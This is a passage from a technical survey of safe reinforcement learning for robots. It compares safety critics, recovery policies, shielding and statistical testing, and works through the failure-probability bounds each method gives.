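Two methods from 2023 changed which policy's risk the critic estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the recovery policy for the rest of the episode. A narrow road therefore no longer gets a high risk estimate just because the task policy drives badly, provided that the recovery policy can drive it safely. The filter should block only actions that lead to a dead end, the paper's term for a state from which failure is unavoidable.

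They prove that the agent never enters a dead end if the environment is deterministic, the recovery policy is optimal, every dead end leads to failure within H steps, and the threshold is γ^H. The proof uses exact values, but the filter could tolerate some error in this setting. The true value is 0 for an action that leads to a safe state and at least γ^H for one that leads to a dead end, so the threshold could be set between the two. For γ = 0.7 and H = 10, the gap is only 0.028. A threshold in the middle would allow errors of up to 0.014, which is a small margin for a neural network's estimates.

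When outcomes are random, the protection is weaker even if the critic is exact, because the task policy can take one small risk after another, as in the repeated-shortcut example.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduced RESPO, whose critic estimates the probability p(s) that a policy starting from state s ever violates the constraint. The practical version adds a discount so that the recursion for this estimate has only one solution. RESPO uses p to set the goal of training in each state, not to filter actions. Where p is near 0, the policy learns to earn reward within the constraint, and where p is near 1, it learns only to reduce future violations. If p is too low in a dangerous state, training puts too much weight on reward there.

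The estimate p should describe the safest policy, not the current one, so it learns more slowly than the policy. When Ganai and colleagues made p learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower, the agent became overcautious and earned little reward.

Ganai and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if there are finitely many states and actions and the learning rates shrink on suitable schedules. The risk estimate converges along with the policy, so it doesn't have to be exact at the start. But the theorem covers only the end of training, and they leave limits on violations during training to future work.

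### Reruns of the 2020 methods

Recovery RL beat SQRL and the other methods in its own experiments. Reruns by other groups gave mixed results.

The most favourable one comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared their dead-end method with Recovery RL and plain SAC on five simulated navigation tasks. The counts are total violations during training, and the rewards are for the trained policies:

| Task | Violations: SAC | Violations: Recovery RL | Violations: dead-end method | Reward: SAC | Reward: Recovery RL | Reward: dead-end method |
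|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Recovery RL had 81% fewer violations than SAC on the easiest task and 93 to 98% fewer on the others. But on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 it earned about a tenth of SAC's reward, and a robot that barely moves towards the goal has few chances to hit anything. Zhang and colleagues also train Recovery RL's critic on the task policy, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues train it on the executed policy. This could make Zhang and colleagues' version more cautious than the original.

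The violation counts exclude the pre-training recordings. Half of the two million recorded steps came from training a SAC agent, and SAC had the most violations of any method in the table. The reduction in violations is real only if those recordings already exist or someone can make them with little harm or expense.

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, found no such savings. They designed four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best policy must operate close to the safety limit. In one of these, the agent receives more reward the further it swings the pole, but must keep it above the horizontal. Luo and Ma gave SQRL and Recovery RL 40,000 recorded steps, did not count the violations in those steps, and tuned both methods as Thananjeyan and colleagues had done.

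Over four runs, SQRL and Recovery RL had about as many unsafe episodes as SAC on three tasks. On the swinging task, SAC had the fewest and Recovery RL the most, and neither SQRL nor Recovery RL learned the task. Even on the simple pendulum, the methods that learn from observed failures needed at least 80 unsafe episodes.

This comparison gave SAC some help. SAC started from a safe policy, and Luo and Ma set its penalty at 30 points per violation because it performed best with that amount. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that reward draws the policy towards the threshold.

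Luo and Ma's own method, CRABS, had no violations. It learns a model of the system's dynamics and a region that the policy should never leave. It started from a safe policy, and its designers specified which states were unsafe, so it did not have to learn them from failures.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) also reran SQRL and Recovery RL in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They used Thananjeyan and colleagues' code on four simulated walking robots, with five seeds. Their own method, SMBPO, uses a learned model to predict ten steps ahead and heavily penalises predicted falls. It achieved rewards similar to or better than those of the model-free safe methods, with a fraction of the violations. They plot the violation totals but give no exact counts. The comparison omits CSC because its code was not available.

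The tuning may explain part of the difference. For the humanoid robot, the search over settings selected γ = 0.6 and ε = 0.4 for the safety critic. Even an exact critic would then accept an action that makes a fall certain in two steps, because 0.6² = 0.36, which is below ε. For the other three robots, the selected settings reject a certain fall only if it is at most two or three steps away. The comparison therefore tests a ten-step prediction against critics with an effective horizon of one to three steps. It shows that these critics were a poor choice for walking robots, but not whether a critic with a longer horizon would have done as well as the model.

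Differences between the underlying learning algorithms can also distort such results. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from a different team, puts Recovery RL and several other safe methods into one framework for simulated driving. The follow-up, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), builds all of them on the same base algorithm, TD3, and warns that such model-free methods may be unable to avoid some safety violations during training.

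All these tests use simulators, and the papers that report the number of runs used at most a handful. The number of runs matters more than the number of episodes because each run trains a new critic, which can have its own errors. Even if all five runs of a method go well, the chance that the next one goes badly could still be as high as 45%, since five good runs in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The reruns can show that a method usually reduces violations on a given task, but not that its failure probability on a new robot is small.

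### Changed dynamics

A critic trained in a simulator may be accurate there and still misjudge the real machine. For example, a robot that drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 1.6 m/s², it needs 4 / 3.2 = 1.25 metres. A critic that was exactly right for the original braking now warns 25 centimetres too late, and nothing in its training data reveals the error.

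SQRL's test with 25% more friction changed the dynamics, but most later comparisons train and test in the same simulated physics. The car tasks move the hazards between episodes without changing how the car drives. MESA, a 2021 method by Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, addresses adaptation more directly by pre-training a critic and a recovery policy to adjust to a different task during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it as a combination of Recovery RL and meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt quickly from little data.

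They ran a related but easier test themselves, in which the physics stayed the same and only the task policy changed. They attached pre-trained pairs, each made up of a critic and a recovery policy, to SAC agents that had learned without them. On PointGoal1, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 75% to 12% with Recovery RL's pair and to 0% with the dead-end pair. On DoggoGoal1, Recovery RL's pair prevented every violation in 500 episodes, but it overrode the task policy in 99% of steps and the reward fell from 17.0 to 0.8. With the dead-end pair, the robot violated the constraint in 0.2% of episodes and the reward was 13.3.

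## Guarantees that tolerate an inaccurate critic

Better training can reduce a critic's errors but not eliminate them. A guarantee can still hold if the bound includes the error, if a model checks each action in place of the critic, if test runs correct the critic after training, or if the designer tests the complete system. Each approach requires the designer to know or supply something else in place of an accurate critic.

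### An error term in the bound

Wagener, Boots and Cheng, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, start with a backup policy, μ, that is already safe from the starting state. Their method, SAILR, compares the risk of a proposed action with the risk of letting the backup policy act now:

A(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,μ)

Q̂(s,a) is the estimated risk of taking the action once and then following the backup policy. Q̂(s,μ) is the average estimate over the backup policy's own actions. If the difference A = Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,μ) exceeds a tolerance η, the backup policy acts instead. When failure is almost certain whatever the agent does, both risks are close to 1 and A is close to 0, so the task policy keeps control. SQRL, CSC and Recovery RL would reject every action in such a state, which Wagener and colleagues consider too cautious because the backup policy cannot help either.

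The guarantee requires the rule to be σ-admissible. In every safe state and for every action, Q̂ must lie between 0 and γ and satisfy:

Q̂(s,a) + σ ≥ c + γ·E[Q̂(s′,μ)]

The right-hand side is one backup of the risk recursion, computed with the critic's own estimates. σ is therefore the largest amount by which any estimate falls below its backup. It is zero for a critic that is exact for the backup policy. A critic that overestimates risk can also have σ = 0, but only if, whenever it overestimates the risk of a state, it also gives a high enough estimate to every action that leads there.

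Theorem 2 then limits J, the discounted failure probability of the executed policy:

J ≤ Q̂(s₀,μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

The first term is the backup policy's estimated risk from the start. In the second term, each step adds at most σ + η to the risk, and the steps' discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. The bound holds for any task policy, even as training changes it, because the critic evaluates the fixed backup policy.

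The effective horizon magnifies small errors. Wagener and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within e of the exact value, σ is at most (1 + γ)e. The effect on the bound is:

| γ | Effective horizon | An error of 0.001 adds | Largest error that adds at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 steps | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.199 | 0.00025 |
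| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 2.0 | 0.000025 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point can thus add 20 percentage points to the bound at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 0.999 it makes the bound useless. CSC's bound is far more sensitive because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice.

Critic errors can be magnified nearly as much as the bound allows. Suppose the backup policy parks the robot and never fails, with γ = 0.99 and η = 0. The task policy always proposes an action with a 0.2% chance of an immediate fall, so the action's exact value is 0.00198, while parking's is 0. The critic estimates 0.00098 for the action and 0.001 for parking. Both estimates are off by only 0.001, but the risky action looks slightly safer than parking, so the filter accepts it at every step. The discounted failure probability is 0.165, compared with the bound of 0.2, and the robot has a 63% chance of falling within 500 steps.

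With a correct model of the environment, each step of look-ahead planning multiplies σ by γ, so halving σ takes 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

σ is hard to set in practice because it has to cover every safe state and every action. Test data can show a neural network's average error, but not its largest error over a continuous space. The designer also needs the backup policy before training starts. This policy can be unsafe in some states and earn little reward, but if it fails often from the starting state, the bound is high from the outset.

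The filter also reduces reward. If P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, the trained policy can lose up to 2P/(1 − γ), plus the learning algorithm's own shortfall. For P = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that follows a circle and on a simulated cheetah that has to keep one of its links within a height range. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO and a method with a CSC-style critic. The main experiments used a cost based on the distance to danger, and several versions of SAILR had a model of the dynamics, so these tests do not show how well SAILR works with a critic trained on a binary failure signal. With one simple rule for the cheetah, based on the link's predicted height, the policy had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe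 afterward, when the filter was off. Wagener and colleagues suspect that this rule blocked every action in some states, leaving the policy no safe alternative to learn.

### A verified backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses simulation instead of a critic to decide whether to allow a proposed action. Like the rollout-based filter that Oh and colleagues tested, its shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches an invariant set within N steps without failing first, the real robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

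An invariant set is a set of safe states that the robot never leaves while it follows the backup policy, such as the states where it stands still well away from the edge. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy can bring the robot from that state to the invariant set within N steps.

Theorem III.1 guarantees that a robot that starts in the invariant set never fails. The proof shows that, at each step, an accepted action always leads to a recoverable state. If the shield rejects the next action, the backup policy follows the route that the simulation has already checked. The backup policy can even be trained with reinforcement learning. If it is poorly trained, fewer states are recoverable and the shield intervenes more often, but the robot still does not fail. In Recovery RL, a poorly trained recovery policy can take over and cause a failure.

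The theorem assumes known, deterministic dynamics, so an error in the model can cause the same failure as an error in the critic. If worn tyres weaken the robot's braking, a simulation based on the original braking triggers intervention too late, as the outdated critic did, although an engineer can at least measure the brakes directly.

Bastani tested the shield only on a simulated cart-pole, where a policy trained on 200-step runs had to control the cart for 1,000 steps. The policy was almost never safe without the shield and always safe with it. Even in this simulation, the guarantee was not strict, because the invariant set came from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

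If the dynamics are random, a shield can usually guarantee safety only with high probability, as *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) notes. One could simulate each action many times with random disturbances, but limiting the risk per step to 0.01% with 99% confidence would require about 46,000 simulations without a failure for every check.

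In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid the sampling and learn the model during training. A Gaussian process predicts the next state from recorded data and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. For each future step, the shield calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. It accepts the task policy's action if all the ellipsoids stay within the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. On cart-pole, selecting an action with a 20-step look-ahead took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds using 5,000 samples.

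Their Theorem 3.1 adds up the risk allowed at each step:

P(failure within T steps) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T

This is an ordinary probability without a discount. At 0.01% per step, a 200-step episode fails with probability at most about 2%. Theorem 4.1 applies this to the learned model, with three further assumptions:

- The dynamics and the backup policy are smooth.
- With high probability, the model's errors stay within its stated uncertainty.
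- The predicted states are close to normally distributed.

The calculation behind the 0.01% has a gap. The default ellipsoids extend 3.82 standard deviations from the centre. In one dimension, that leaves less than 0.01% of a normal distribution on each side, but with cart-pole's four state variables, about 0.6% lies outside the ellipsoid. The check still keeps the chance of crossing any one limit at any one step below 0.01%. However, cart-pole has four limits (two for the cart's position and two for the pole's angle), and the default look-ahead is 20 steps. When these chances are added, the risk of a failed recovery could reach 0.5% per check, and the total over 200 checks exceeds 100%. The true risk is probably much lower, since these events overlap and most checks happen far from the limits, but the stated proof does not establish the 2%.

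The normality assumption also held only partly. In the technical appendix, Goodall and Belardinelli tested the predicted distributions for normality with 5,000 samples per step, and 13 of the 21 steps in one obstacle-avoidance task failed. With so many samples the test detects even small deviations, but a limit of 0.01% depends on the extreme tails, where small deviations matter most.

The experiments tested the shield on cart-pole, mountain car, point robots that avoid obstacles, vehicles with a speed limit, and a one-legged hopping robot. By the end of training, none of the five runs per task had violations. Some violations occurred early in training because the model's uncertainty estimates were not yet reliable, and the first data came from random actions. The designers also had some knowledge of the dynamics, since they used the equations or a linear approximation of them to build the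 backup policies.

On the hopper, which has 11 observed variables, the verified region was so small that the shield overrode the task policy at every step. The robot still earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. In a cart-pole task that rewarded movement, the shielded agent earned 31 points, while CPO earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

### A stricter threshold chosen from test runs

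A designer can also keep the learned critic and measure how often it is wrong. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this for DeepReach, whose learned value predicts how far the system will stay from danger, so high values are good. They take all states with a value above some threshold, draw N of them at random, and simulate the learned safety policy from each. If k of these runs fail, they choose p so that:

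Σ C(N,i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

The left-hand side is the chance of at most k failures if the safety policy fails from a share p of the states. Theorem 2 states that, with confidence 1 − β, the true share is at most p. If p is too high, the designer raises the threshold and tests the smaller set.

Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that must avoid each other, with nine state variables in total. In one set of 3,684,118 runs, 731 failed, so with 90% confidence at most 0.021% of the states were unsafe. The choice of threshold trades the guaranteed safe share against the size of the certified region, which grew from 56% to 81% of the state space when they accepted a safe share of 99.974% instead of 99.999%.

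Testing several thresholds on the same runs and keeping the most favourable one could invalidate the confidence level. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so testing 1,000 thresholds would leave a total error probability of at most 10⁻¹³. At the usual 5%, the total could reach 100% after twenty thresholds, which would leave no confidence in the result.

A stricter threshold cannot make up for a very inaccurate critic. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no threshold brought the unsafe share down to 0.01%. After Lin and Bansal retrained the value function on the outcomes of simulated runs, they could certify 19% of the space.

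Conformal prediction leads to the same result. It measures a predictor's errors on held-out examples and uses them to bound the error on a new example from the same source. Lin and Bansal prove that the two approaches are equivalent for this problem. Later work applies conformal prediction to other learned safety values. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses it to correct a value function before deriving the safe set from it. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, uses it to bound the gap between the learned value and the safety the learned policy achieves.

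The limit p applies to states drawn in the same way as the test states, but the task policy determines which states the robot visits. If the unsafe 0.01% of states lie along the shortest route, a policy that learns to take that route can reach them in every episode. If the robot visits unsafe states at most w times as often as the test sampled them, the limit rises to w × p, so a limit of 0.01% becomes 1% when w = 100. However, w is rarely known in advance.

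All the test runs used the same fixed safety policy. Further training changes that policy and the set of states above the threshold, so the old runs no longer apply. The result also covers only a single handover to the safety policy at a sampled state, whereas an episode may contain many handovers, each of which could fail.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) relaxes both conditions but gives a weaker guarantee. After each step, it compares the earlier safety value with the value of the state the system reached, and adjusts the threshold according to the difference. This limits the average rate of actions that the *learned* value function classifies as unsafe. If the function is wrong in the same way along a whole path, successive values agree and the threshold may not change before the failure.

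### Testing the complete system

The most direct approach is to freeze the task policy, critic, threshold and recovery policy, run the whole system and count the failures. If the failure probability per episode is p, then n independent episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 20 ≈ 3.0. This is Lin and Bansal's formula with k = 0 and β = 0.05, applied to episodes instead of states.

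| Episodes | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |

So 300 episodes without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure probability. The calculation requires no knowledge of the critic, the discount or the dynamics, and it counts all failures, including those from late warnings and poor recoveries. But the test episodes must resemble those in actual use, and failures during the test must be tolerable, since a robot with a true failure probability of 1% would fall about three times in 300 episodes.

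The designer must also fix the number of episodes in advance and count every test. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 episodes without a failure. If the designer makes twenty trivial changes and repeats the test after each, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes.

The same arithmetic applies to the hopper's shield. Goodall and Belardinelli checked each candidate invariant set with 256 simulated runs. Even if no run left the set, the 95% upper limit on the probability of leaving it is about 1.2%, more than a hundred times the 0.01% that the shield allows per step.

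Whole-system testing cannot certify a policy that is still learning. If the agent updates its policy after every episode, 300 clean episodes test 300 different policies once each. One clean episode gives a 95% confidence upper limit of 95% on that policy's failure probability. Together, the 300 episodes limit the average failure probability of those past policies to about 1% at the same confidence level, but they set no limit for the next policy, which may have just learned a shortcut along the edge.

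### A model-free filter that assumes an optimal critic

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) describe their method as having theoretical guarantees under optimal conditions and being robust otherwise. Their Theorem 1 states that, given the optimal Q-function, the filter keeps the agent among the states from which it can stay safe. They say that the filter loses its guarantees with a suboptimal critic.

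Their reward design solves a problem that SQRL has with discounting. The agent earns between 0 and 1 per step while it is safe, and the penalty for failing at step t is 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). This penalty grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so it always outweighs the rewards collected before the failure. In the optimal Q-function, all doomed states therefore have negative values and all safe states have positive values, so the correct threshold is 0.

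A learned Q-function has no such known boundary, so Sue and colleagues adjust the threshold by hand. For a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a search over settings led to a threshold of about 67. With that threshold, the car had no violations in 100 test episodes for each of ten training runs. If those episodes weren't used to choose the threshold, the result supports an upper limit of about 3% on each trained system's violation rate. They also attached the filter to four policies that had not trained alongside it, three from other learning algorithms and one that acted at random. Only one of the learned policies had violations, in 1.2% of episodes.

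They also used the filter on a soft robotic limb that was meant to bend no more than 30 degrees. Their simulator's predictions were off by about 15 degrees, and the filter needed a threshold of 90 on the real limb. The limb stayed within its range, but the filter was very conservative. Raising the threshold until there are no more failures is similar to Lin and Bansal's correction, but it does not give a failure probability without a fixed sampling procedure.

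### What each guarantee requires

| Approach | What the designer must have beforehand | During training? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error term in the bound (SAILR) | A backup policy that is safe from the start, and a limit on σ | Yes, for any task policy | Discounted failure probability |
| Verified backup policy | An invariant set, and a model that is correct or has reliable uncertainty | Yes, but a learned model needs enough data first | Failure over the whole run or within T steps |
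| Threshold from test runs | A finished critic and safety policy, and a simulator or another place to test them | No | Share of sampled states from which the safety policy fails |
| Whole-system test | A finished system, and realistic episodes in which failures are tolerable | No | Failure probability per episode |

Only SAILR and the verified backup policy can protect an agent while it learns, and both need a backup policy to be available from the first step. Because that policy never changes, the designer can test it before training. If the robot completes 3,000 episodes under the backup policy alone without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the policy's risk of failure per episode is 0.1%. For SAILR, this test provides evidence about the first term of the bound but not the second, because σ also depends on actions the backup policy never takes.
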